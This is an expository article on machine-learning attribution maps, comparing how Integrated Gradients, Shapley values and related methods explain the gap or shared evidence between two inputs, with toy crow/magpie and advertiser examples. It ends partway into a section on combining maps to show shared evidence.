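# Comparing attribution maps across two inputs: what two predictions share and what separates them

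## What does an attribution map show, and what can be asked about two inputs?

An attribution map is a list or image of scores that show how much each feature of an input contributed to an output of a machine-learning model. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the columns of a loan application or the words of a sentence. Engineers and researchers compute these maps to check what a model relies on, for instance whether an image classifier identifies a bird by its plumage or by the branch it sits on.

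Most methods for producing these maps take one input at a time, but many practical questions involve two. A loan officer may want to know why the model accepted one applicant and rejected another with nearly the same record. A radiologist may want to know what two scans with the same diagnosis have in common. Placing two maps side by side, or subtracting one from the other, can answer such questions only if it is clear which of several possible quantities the maps divide up.

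### Scores, probabilities and maps

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Given an input $x$, it first computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$, a real number that practitioners call a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and that class is the prediction. But a class's score can change without changing its probability, and vice versa, because every score appears in the denominator. The probability of "crow" can rise because the evidence for a crow got stronger or because the evidence for a magpie got weaker, and adding ten to every score changes no probability. Anyone who computes a map therefore has to choose whether to explain the score or the probability. They usually choose the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*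 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, takes the value before the softmax as the quantity to explain.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. Suppose it knows three classes (crow, magpie and cat) and uses three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how clearly a bird's shape is visible, how black the animal is, and how much white patching it has. The cat score is always 0, and the other two are

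$$f_{\text{crow}} = 3\,\text{shape} + 4\,\text{black} - 2\,\text{white}, \qquad f_{\text{magpie}} = 3\,\text{shape} + 2\,\text{black} + 2\,\text{white}.$$

Photograph $x$ has shape 1, black 1 and white 0. It scores 7 for crow and 5 for magpie, and the model predicts a crow with probability 0.88. Photograph $y$ has shape 1, black 0.5 and white 1. It scores 3 for crow and 6 for magpie, and the model predicts a magpie with probability 0.95. In the crow map for $x$, shape contributes 3, blackness contributes 4 and white patches contribute 0.

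Attribution is easy for the toy model because it is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. In a neural network, features interact, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing their joint effects among them.

It also needs a point of comparison. In the definition that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave, an attribution is always relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. Their reasoning was that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly imagine the cause absent. A network offers no way to leave a pixel out, since something has to go into that slot, so the baseline supplies the stand-in values. For images it is often a black picture, for text a vector of zeros, for tabular data perhaps the average case. (In the toy, it is an input with all three features at 0.)

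The value chosen to represent a feature's absence can make an attribution map misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. Zero is a convenient baseline, but a blood sugar of zero is fatal. If a patient did have that reading, the feature would get a score of zero because it matches the baseline, even though it would be the most alarming fact in the record. Similarly, the black parts of a killer whale get a score of zero when the baseline is a black image.

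Two properties do a lot of work once maps get compared. Completeness requires the scores $\phi_i$ of all features to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that one can read the map as dividing up $f(x)$ itself.

Under the other rule, the dummy rule, a feature that does not affect the model's output gets a score of zero. Some methods in use break this rule. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, seven of which had zero weight in the trained model. One common variant of the Shapley value, which fills in absent features based on what one would expect from the training data, still gave those seven nonzero scores, while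 the variant that uses a single baseline input gave them zero.

That variant, and the method called Integrated Gradients, are the two worth having in formulas. Both satisfy completeness and the dummy rule. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each feature, along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

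The gradient at $x$ alone can miss a feature's contribution because networks saturate. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the feature no credit, although it produced the entire output. The integral includes the gradient along the rise, so it gives the feature a score of 1. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. If the scores add up to something far from the total that completeness requires, there were too few steps.

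The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. With a single baseline it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f\big(x_{S\cup\{i\}};\,x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S;\,x'_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and the notation $(x_S; x'_{\text{rest}})$ stands for a hybrid input, which takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all others from the baseline. The weights look forbidding but encode something simple. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their values in $x$ one at a time in random order, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ switches, and average over all orders.

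The two methods can split the same total differently. Suppose $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because whichever feature switches second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. When comparing two inputs, both maps therefore have to come from the same method.

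Two other methods are very common in work on images. One is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which uses the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a grid that registers where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each feature map, averages it into one weight per map, and adds up the maps using those weights. It then drops the negative values, which leaves a coarse heatmap of the regions that favour the class, 14 by 14 cells for the networks used in the paper.

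In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) started from the output instead and passed it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it, typically in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to $f(x)$. Positive values indicate evidence for the class, and negative values indicate evidence against it.

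Relevance propagation is complete in the sense just given, although Sarpong and Commey note that some of its rules can give nonzero relevance to a dummy feature. Grad-CAM is not complete. Subtracting one Grad-CAM map from another shows where the two heatmaps differ, but the resulting values do not add up to the gap between the two outputs, so they do not show what fraction of the gap a region accounts for.

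### Four numbers to explain

Given two inputs and at least two classes, people tend to confuse four questions, each about a different number. In the table, $P$ is crow and $Q$ is magpie. The last three columns divide the number among the toy model's features, with the all-zero input as the baseline.

| Question | Number to explain | Value | Shape | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supports "crow" in both photographs? | $f_P(x)$ and $f_P(y)$, side by side | 7 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 0 and −2 |
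| Why does $x$ score higher than $y$ for "crow"? | $f_P(x) - f_P(y)$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Why is $x$ a crow and $y$ a magpie? | $[f_P(x) - f_Q(x)] - [f_P(y) - f_Q(y)]$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Why is $x$ a crow rather than a magpie? | $f_P(x) - f_Q(x)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Finding shared evidence involves two numbers, but it doesn't divide up their sum or their difference. Completeness holds for each map separately and doesn't constrain their overlap, so whoever combines the maps has to choose a rule for what counts as "in both". In the toy example, any sensible rule selects shape and blackness, but shape contributes exactly as much to "magpie". A feature can therefore support a class in every photograph of it without helping to distinguish that class from a similar one.

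For the gap in one class's score there is a single number, and two ways to divide it. One can subtract the map of $y$ from the map of $x$, both computed against the same baseline $x'$. The baseline's output then cancels:

$$[f_c(x) - f_c(x')] - [f_c(y) - f_c(x')] = f_c(x) - f_c(y)$$

Alternatively, one can compare the inputs directly by computing the map of $x$ with $y$ as the baseline instead of a neutral input. This map and the difference between the two neutral-baseline maps both add up to the gap between the two predictions. They are identical for an additive model, but they can credit different features when features interact.

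A higher score for a class also doesn't make the class more likely. The toy model scores a sharp photograph with shape 1, black 1 and white 0.75 at 5.5 for crow and 6.5 for magpie, so it predicts magpie. It scores a murky photograph with shape 0.5, black 0.5 and white 0 at 3.5 for crow and 2.5 for magpie, so it predicts crow. The crow score is higher for the photograph labelled magpie, so the difference in crow scores doesn't explain why the two photographs got different labels.

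Differences in label call for the margin, which is the score for one class minus the score for another, $m(x) = f_P(x) - f_Q(x)$. It is tied to the prediction in a way that a lone score isn't. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominators, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p_P(x)}{p_Q(x)} = f_P(x) - f_Q(x),$$

so the margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, whatever the rest are doing. For the crow photograph it is 2 and for the magpie photograph it is −3. The quantity that separates them is the change of 5, of which white patches account for 4. In the gap between crow scores alone, white patches and blackness had tied at 2 each. Same model, same two photographs, and a different feature on top depending on which number one chose.

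The change in margin is larger than needed to flip the label. Adding full white patches to $x$ lowers its margin from 2 to −2, which is enough to change the label to magpie, whereas halving its blackness alone lowers the margin only to 1. A map of the change divides up the whole difference in margin between the two inputs and does not show where between them the label flips.

The remaining contrast is between two classes for a single photograph. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both linear in the model, so the map of a difference between two outputs is the difference between their maps. A margin map is therefore the map for $P$ minus the map for $Q$, and whatever supports both classes equally cancels, as shape does in the toy example. This rule fails for Grad-CAM because it discards negative values, and its contrastive versions omit that step.

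There is decent evidence that the subtraction is worth doing. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments that Wang and Wang had published in 2022. The method under review explains the probability instead of the score, and for gradients this turns out to be a contrast in disguise. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla f_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla f_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t},$$

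which is the gradient for the target class $t$ minus an average over its rivals, each rival weighted by how probable it is. With one strong rival this is close to the gradient of the margin.

Eriksson and colleagues then took a network that identifies bird species and selected photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the runner-up held 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for the runner-up and blurred everything else. The runner-up's share rose to 0.461 with an ordinary Grad-CAM map and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. If the ordinary map had isolated what favours the runner-up over the top species, the runner-up's share should have risen well past one half, so much of what the map marked was evidently good evidence for both species. In a separate test on nine image networks,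 changing pixels slightly along the ordinary gradient raised the class score, while changing them along the contrastive gradient raised the probability and the accuracy.

The toy's margin map attributes the whole 2 to blackness and nothing to white patches. Yet a birdwatcher asked why this is a crow rather than a magpie would surely mention that it has no white on it. The map cannot show this, because neither $x$ nor the baseline has white patches. This is the same problem as in the blood-sugar example, and it is more serious for contrastive questions than for ordinary ones, because a missing feature so often rules out the alternative.

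### Agreement, difference and contrast

In 1843, John Stuart Mill described two methods for answering questions of this form. By the method of agreement, if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. Food poisoning investigators use this method when they look for the one dish that all the sick students ate. The method of difference compares an instance in which the phenomenon occurs with one in which it doesn't. If the two differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is taken to be responsible.

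Searching for evidence that two inputs share resembles Mill's method of agreement, and explaining a gap between them resembles his method of difference. The fit is loose because Mill's conditions almost never hold. Two photographs of birds differ in thousands of pixels and agree in thousands more, so attribution methods have to use a rule to divide credit among many features, whereas Mill hoped to find a single cause. Attribution methods do have one advantage over Mill's, because a model will accept a hybrid of the two photographs. An investigator can therefore create a pair that differs in only one feature, but this means running the model on pictures unlike any it has seen.

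Explaining an event takes more than finding its causes, because it has far more causes than an explanation needs. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains the fire. His earlier paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), proposed the difference condition. Someone who explains why P happened rather than Q has to name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Oxygen doesn't explain why there was a fire on one day rather than another, because it was present on both days.

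Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, applied the condition to AI, using the example of a crow and a magpie. A system's explanation of why an image is a crow can reasonably cite the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, but its explanation of why the image is a crow instead of a magpie should leave out everything that magpies also have.

Miller agrees with Lipton that "why P rather than Q?" is a different question from "why P and not Q?", although Temple argued in 1988 that the first is only a longer way of asking the second. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Knowing only that the animal in an image has four wings is enough to explain why the program called it a bee rather than a fly, because flies have two, but not enough to explain why it called it a bee. The contrastive question is easier to answer, so the two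 questions can't be the same. The margin between two scores is easier to explain in much the same way, because one can ignore every feature that raises both scores equally.

Miller also distinguished counterfactual questions from bi-factual ones. In a counterfactual question, someone asks why P happened rather than Q, where Q did not happen. In a bi-factual question, both happened in different situations, and someone asks why P happened in one and Q in the other. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates the distinction as whether the contrast is true (bi-factual) or false (counterfactual).

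Three of the four numbers match these kinds of question easily. The margin at one input corresponds to a counterfactual question, since the photograph of the crow was never classified as anything else. The gap in one class's score and the change in margin correspond to bi-factual questions, because the model produced both outputs. When both inputs get the same label, the two facts are the scores. Shared evidence is harder to match. Miller allows a bi-factual question about why two situations had the same outcome, but he assumes the person asking expected them to differ. Asking only what evidence the model uses to predict "crow" is closer to Mill's method of agreement.

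When Miller wrote, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed the bi-factual kind, although there was demand for it. In a 2019 study of diagnosis in intensive care, some clinicians asked to see past patients with similar symptoms who had not necessarily received the same diagnosis. Miller's definition also covers a change of model between the two situations, such as when a system gives a different answer to the same input after an update.

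Mixing up the two kinds causes a problem even in the toy example. Suppose somebody asks why $x$ is a crow rather than a magpie and is given a comparison with photograph $y$. The comparison credits the white patches correctly, which is an improvement on the margin map. But it also gives blackness a point, because the magpie in $y$ happens to be half as black as the crow. Averaging over a group of magpies would dilute such accidents of a single photograph, but would make the comparison less sharp.

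Miller's contrastive causes also differ from an attribution map in that they come in pairs, such as four wings in the actual case and two in the contrast case. A map has only one number per feature. It can show how many points the wings were worth, but someone has to look at both pictures to find out that one has four wings and the other has two. These causes are also causes of the program's output. As Miller points out, having eight legs makes the program answer "spider" but doesn't make the animal a spider.

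This scheme also covers the ordinary map of a single input. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) classifies Grad-CAM and related methods under "Why P?", a question with no contrast. However, methods with an explicit baseline do compute a contrast. They divide $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features, where $x$ might be a photograph and $x'$ a black image, and the model produces an output for both. Formally, this is already a bi-factual comparison, although nobody is interested in the model's output for the black image itself.

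## What changes when the other input replaces the neutral baseline?

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value accept any input as the baseline, including the second of two inputs being compared. Let $A(x;b)$ be the map of $x$ against a baseline $b$, with a score $A_i(x;b)$ for each feature $i$. The gap between the outputs for $x$ and $y$ can then be divided with either the difference of maps, $A(x;b) - A(y;b)$, which uses the same neutral $b$ twice, or the direct comparison, $A(x;y)$, which needs no neutral input.

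By completeness, both sets of scores sum to $f(x) - f(y)$. Checking this sum is the usual way to confirm that an attribution ran properly, but it does not distinguish the two sets.

Published methods in finance use both direct comparison and differences of maps. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes how a lender can explain a rejection by direct comparison. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would accept, either the same one for everybody or one suited to the rejected applicant, and divides the difference in predicted default risk among the applicants' characteristics. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) uses a difference of maps to compare transactions that a model has scored for risk. It computes a map for each transaction with SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value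 methods, and checks that the attributions add up to the model's output. It then subtracts the average map of several reference transactions from the map of the transaction in question and calls the features with the largest differences "divergence drivers". The two procedures can identify different features even when the model and the two cases are the same.

### A price that stayed the same

The simplest example has two features and one multiplication. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) studied how to divide a change in a known formula among its variables. One of their examples was an advertiser whose spending is the number of clicks times the cost per click. Suppose the advertiser gets $u$ thousand clicks at $v$ dollars each, so its spending in thousands of dollars is $f(u,v) = uv$. Last week was $y = (1,3)$ and this week is $x = (2,3)$. Spending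 doubled from 3 to 6 thousand dollars while the cost per click stayed at 3 dollars.

For a product of two features, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores:

$$A_u(x;y) = (x_u - y_u)\,\frac{x_v + y_v}{2}, \qquad A_v(x;y) = (x_v - y_v)\,\frac{x_u + y_u}{2}$$

Each feature's change is weighted by the average level of the other feature. When both features change, part of the gap between the predictions comes from the two changes together, and the averages split that part evenly between the features. Investment analysts face the same leftover when they compare a portfolio with a benchmark, because returns multiply the amounts invested. According to Sun and Sundararajan, analysts usually list the leftover as a third term, which completes the sum but explains nothing.

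With the baseline $b = (0,0)$, the formulas give:

| | Clicks | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of this week, $A(x;b)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Map of last week, $A(y;b)$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Difference of maps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Direct comparison, $A(x;y)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The whole increase came from extra clicks, but the difference of maps assigns half of it to the price, which did not change. An advertiser who read the difference as a list of causes might renegotiate the price.

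This isn't necessarily an error, though. A price of 3 dollars contributed 1.5 to last week's bill and 3 to this week's, because this week it applied to twice as many clicks. The difference of maps measures how much each feature's contribution changed, while the direct comparison measures how much of the change in the bill came from a change in each feature. The two differ whenever the value of one feature affects how much another contributes, and someone asking why spending went up almost certainly wants the direct comparison.

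### The detour through the baseline

Integrated Gradients collects credit along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Travelling the same line backwards reverses every step and so flips every sign, which means that $-A(y;b) = A(b;y)$. The difference of maps is therefore a sum of two journeys:

$$A(x;b) - A(y;b) = A(b;y) + A(x;b)$$

This is the attribution accumulated along the path from $y$ to $b$ and then to $x$, whereas the direct comparison uses the straight line from $y$ to $x$.

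For the advertiser, the detour starts at last week's figures. Clicks and price shrink together to zero, and the fall in price lowers the bill by 1.5. Both then grow to this week's figures, and the rise in price adds 3 because it applies to more clicks. The price therefore gets a net credit of 1.5, even though it is the same in both weeks. On the straight line, the price never changes, so it gets no credit.

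Swapping the two inputs also flips every sign in the Shapley value with a single baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, even though its paths switch features one at a time instead of moving them all together. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) lists this property among the advantages of comparing pairs.

Sun and Sundararajan considered the difference of maps, with zero as the baseline, and rejected it as naive because it depends on how the function behaves between each point and zero, rather than between the two points. They also pointed out that it breaks two axioms. One requires a score of zero for any variable that doesn't affect the output in the range between the two points, and the difference of maps violates it in the example of the unchanged price. The other requires that the scores not depend on where a variable's scale has its zero,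 so switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not change them.

The second violation is easy to produce by accident, because data pipelines routinely subtract a column's average before passing the column to a model. Suppose a pipeline subtracts 3 from every price and the model adds it back, so the model's outputs stay the same. An all-zero baseline now represents a price of 3 dollars instead of 0 dollars, and the difference of maps changes from (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 0).

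Two later papers help to locate the disagreement. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once a smooth path is chosen, a few axioms leave only one way to divide the credit along it. The choice of path remains open, and the two comparisons make it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues had cited a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy rule and a requirement that equivalent networks get equal maps. But *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that the theorem comes from cost-sharing theory, where shares cannot be negative, and covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction. The difference of maps satisfies all four requirements, but the theorem does not cover it because the detour through the baseline is generally not monotone.

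Subtracting maps computed against a zero baseline does not guarantee that each feature's attribution has the right sign. In another pair of weeks, clicks fall from 4 to 1 and the price rises from 1 to 2, so spending drops from 4 to 2. The direct comparison gives clicks −4.5 and the price +2.5, as expected when a higher price partly offsets a loss of clicks. The difference of maps against zero gives each of them −1, so the price increase appears to reduce spending. For a product of two features and a zero baseline, the difference of maps always divides the change in output equally between the features, regardless of how each one changed.

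### Additive models and interactions

None of this matters for an additive model. Let $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. By linearity, the map of $f$ is the sum of the maps of its pieces. The piece $f_i$ depends on one feature only, so the dummy rule gives every other feature zero and completeness gives feature $i$ the whole change:

$$A_i(x;b) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$$

Subtracting the same expression for $y$ cancels $f_i(b_i)$ and leaves $f_i(x_i) - f_i(y_i)$, which is $A_i(x;y)$. The proof isn't specific to Integrated Gradients. Sun and Sundararajan show that for additive functions, only one attribution method satisfies these rules.

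For other models, the size of the disagreement has a neat geometric form. Sun and Sundararajan used Stokes' theorem, which turns an integral around a closed loop into an integral over the area inside it, to compare the credit that two paths collect. Going from $y$ to $b$ to $x$ and straight back to $y$ makes a triangle $T$. With two features, the disagreement about $v$ is

$$\big[A_v(x;b) - A_v(y;b)\big] - A_v(x;y) = \pm\iint_T \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,du\,dv,$$

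where the sign depends on which way round the loop runs. The mixed derivative inside the integral measures interaction, meaning how much the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. For $f = uv$ it equals 1 everywhere. The advertiser's triangle has a base of 1 and a height of 3, so its area is 1.5, which is the amount of credit that the difference of maps moves from clicks to price.

With more features, each pair that includes the feature in question adds a term of the same kind. Every term involves a mixed derivative, so the two comparisons disagree only when features interact. Even a mild interaction can add up when the baseline is far from two similar inputs, because the triangle is then long. If the baseline lies on the line through $x$ and $y$, there is no triangle, and the two comparisons agree for any model.

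### Direct comparisons do not chain

Distances along a road add up, and one might expect explanations to do so too. If $A(y;b)$ explains how the advertiser got from nothing to last week's spending, and $A(x;y)$ explains the step from last week to this week, their sum should explain the whole journey. It doesn't:

$$A(x;y) + A(y;b) = (3,0) + (1.5,1.5) = (4.5,1.5), \qquad A(x;b) = (3,3)$$

Both add up to 6, but they divide it differently. Explaining a year's growth week by week and adding up the results will generally give a different answer from comparing only the first week with the last, even though the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

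Unless the model is additive, no attribution method can satisfy completeness, give zero to every feature with the same value in both inputs, and chain. Chaining means that $A_i(x;y) = A_i(x;b) - A_i(y;b)$ for any fixed $b$. When $x$ and $y$ share the value of feature $i$, the left side is zero, so $A_i(x;b)$ and $A_i(y;b)$ are equal whatever the other features are. Each score therefore depends only on its own feature, and by completeness the output is the sum of these scores plus a constant, which makes the model additive.

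For a model with interactions, no method can both give unchanged features zero credit and produce attributions that add up across a chain of inputs. Direct comparisons, which use one input as the baseline for the other, give unchanged features no credit, but the attributions from A to B and from B to C may not add up to those from A to C. Differences between maps that share a neutral baseline do add up, because B's map cancels, but they credit features that did not change.

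Chaining is useful when there are many cases. An analyst with 1,000 transactions can compute 1,000 maps against one baseline and obtain any comparison by subtraction. The comparisons are also consistent, so if income counts for more in A than in B, and for more in B than in C, it counts for more in A than in C. Comparing every pair directly would take 499,500 maps and wouldn't guarantee this consistency. Chaining only works when the difference between two scores is meaningful, which isn't the case for some attribution methods.

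### What each comparison leaves out

A direct comparison assigns zero attribution to any feature with the same value in both inputs. Sarpong and Commey call this property missingness and list it among the standard axioms. It is useful for finding differences, but it can leave out the most important fact about both cases. If two loan applicants both have low scores mainly because they have been bankrupt, a direct comparison assigns bankruptcy zero attribution.

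A shared feature may also affect the other features' scores. Had the price been 30 dollars in both weeks, the same thousand extra clicks would have scored 30 instead of 3, and the price would still have scored zero. Xu and colleagues call such features "dummy pairs" and note that they never receive any attribution but determine the region in which one evaluates the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi applied this property to loan refusals. Applicants can change their qualifications but not their age, so the baseline can be chosen to match the applicant on everything unchangeable, which leaves the map to divide the gap between the two predictions among the other features. This seems sensible for advising an applicant, but it would be badly misleading as an audit of the model, because age would get a score of zero however heavily the model relied on it.

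In medicine, it can help to choose a baseline that matches most of the input. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that if an ideal baseline differs from a patient's scan only in the diseased region, Integrated Gradients gives zero to everything outside that region and divides the whole difference between the two predictions within it. Such a baseline rarely exists in an archive, so they generated approximations. A blank baseline can instead give zero to the signs of disease. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, a disease may show up as the absence of normal pressure, and a baseline of zeros matches the very values a doctor would want to see marked.

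*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, gives other reasons for abandoning neutral baselines. The model receives each patch of a slide as a vector of learned features, and a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning in that space. A baseline that averages the dataset tends to resemble the most common class. For slides with tumours, the method therefore uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline.

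A difference of maps keeps the shared features in view, but at the price of depending on $b$. For the advertiser's two weeks and a baseline price of $b_v$, it gives

$$\text{clicks: } \frac{3 + b_v}{2}, \qquad \text{price: } \frac{3 - b_v}{2}.$$

The split of credit depends on the baseline price but not on the baseline number of clicks. A baseline price of 0 splits the credit equally, a price of 3 reproduces the direct comparison, and a price of 6 gives clicks 4.5 and the unchanged price −1.5. If no baseline is clearly correct, none of these splits is clearly correct either.

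Choices of this kind make a large difference in real models. Xu and colleagues explained a model's price for a house of 1,360 square feet. When they filled in absent features with values from the training data without regard to the house's other features, its floor area lowered the price by about 97,000 dollars. When they used values consistent with the features already known, it lowered the price by 316,000 dollars. To compare such methods fairly, they divided the difference between two houses' scores for a feature by the difference in the feature's value, which gives a rate such as dollars per square foot. They describe this rate as independent of the baseline, which is true for additive models. In the advertiser's case, however, the rate per thousand clicks is $(3+b_v)/2$, which depends on the baseline.

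Direct comparisons also depend on the choice of partner. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the model is smooth enough, moving the baseline away from the ideal one changes the map at most in proportion to the distance. In a synthetic dataset where they knew the ideal baseline, map quality fell gradually as they moved from it towards a baseline of zeros. This bound covers the worst case, so it shows little about how much the map will change for any particular pair. Still, people can see how a different partner changes the question, because they can look at the other applicant or house. With a neutral baseline, it is harder to inspect what "no floor area" would mean for a house.

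### Hybrid inputs

Computing Baseline Shapley for two inputs requires running the model on hybrids of them. If one input is a small flat with one bathroom and the other is a mansion with seven, the hybrids include a 500-square-foot flat with seven bathrooms. A model trained on real sales will have had no similar examples, so its output for that flat is an extrapolation, but the average doesn't give it less weight for that reason. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem when they introduced Integrated Gradients, and speculated that such combinations could cause artefacts in the map.

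Sarpong and Commey recount a dispute among statisticians over this objection. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended replacing features without regard to the values of the others for almost all purposes, arguing that the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that in risk management this means evaluating the model at points that real data never reach, and that strongly correlated features can get implausibly large scores as a result. They instead filled in absent features with values that fit the known ones. This avoids the seven-bathroom flat but breaks the dummy rule. Hybrids are acceptable if the question is only what the model computes, because the model does produce those outputs.

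Integrated Gradients does not mix features in this way, but its straight-line path has a similar weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that the path from a black image to a photograph contains the same photograph at different intensities, which is more realistic than a patchwork of black and original pixels. That advantage shrinks when the baseline is a second photograph, because the image halfway between a crow and a magpie looks like a double exposure. Geiger and colleagues likewise point out that a baseline scan from the training data is realistic in itself, but if its anatomy is unrelated to the patient's, the path between the two scans runs through implausible images.

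The obvious remedy is to choose a similar partner. Two inputs have 1,022 hybrids if they differ in ten features but only six if they differ in three. Xu and colleagues select partners either by a general measure of similarity or by criteria from the field. They follow the way estate agents value a home, which is to take a similar one that sold recently and adjust its price for the differences. But the more alike the partners are, the more features get an attribution of zero, so the gain in realism reduces coverage.

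### When Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree

The choice between the two methods doesn't always matter. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, worked out when both give the same scores for a pair of inputs. The scores match for additive models, plain products of features, and sums of the two. But for $f = uv^2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives each feature one half, while Integrated Gradients gives $u$ one third and $v$ two thirds. The scores also differ for a function that returns the larger of two features. Such functions arise naturally in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

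Sun and Sundararajan proved that if the methods agree for every pair of inputs, a smooth function must be the sum of an additive part and a multilinear part, in which no term contains a feature to a higher power than one. Feng and colleagues later thought there were probably many other cases of agreement, but this result had already settled the matter for smooth functions. Sun and Sundararajan's proof uses the same areas as before. With two features, the straight line cuts the rectangle between the inputs into two triangles, and Baseline Shapley averages the two routes along the edges. The average matches the straight line only if the interaction adds up to the same amount in both triangles. For this to hold in every rectangle, the mixed derivative has to be constant.

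Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can disagree by only a small amount. For $(u+v)^3$ between $(0,0)$ and $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi report that Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to $u$ and 36 to $v$, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46.

In a simulation, Feng and colleagues also generated 10,000 cases from an additive formula with five features, trained ReLU networks on them, and compared the two methods' scores at 100 points, using a fixed reference. The scores would have been identical for the true formula. They differed somewhat but not substantially for the trained networks, which had evidently picked up interactions that were not in the formula. In a second simulation, with eight features and several kinds of interaction, the differences were not much larger for the trained models than for the true formula. Feng and colleagues concluded that the choice of method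 should depend on convenience. They favoured Baseline Shapley because Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which models built from decision trees don't have.

Because the two methods agree here, using one to check the other won't show whether you chose the wrong comparison. The advertiser's formula is a plain product, so both methods give (3, 0) for the direct comparison and (1.5, 1.5) for the difference of maps.

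### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison | Advertiser's example (clicks, price) |
|---|---|---|
| What did each feature contribute in each case, including features that both share? | The two maps against a neutral baseline, side by side | (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) |
| Which features' contributions changed, even if their values did not? | Difference of maps | (1.5, 1.5) |
| How much of the gap comes from each difference between the two inputs? | Direct comparison | (3, 0) |
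| How do many cases compare on one consistent scale? | Differences of maps, with the same baseline throughout | (1.5, 1.5) for this pair |
| What accounts for the gap among the features a person can change? | Direct comparison with a partner matched on all the others | (3, 0) if the price is beyond the advertiser's control |

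## How can two maps be combined to show shared evidence for a class?

A direct comparison gives no credit to features with the same value in both inputs, so it cannot show what two predictions have in common. Showing shared evidence requires a separate map for each input, $r$ and $s$, computed against the same neutral baseline, and a rule for combining them. The usual rules combine the scores $r_i$ and $s_i$ for each feature $i$, so feature $i$ must represent the same thing in both inputs. Table columns meet this requirement, but pixels generally don't, because the same position may show a wheel in one photograph and a hedge in the other.

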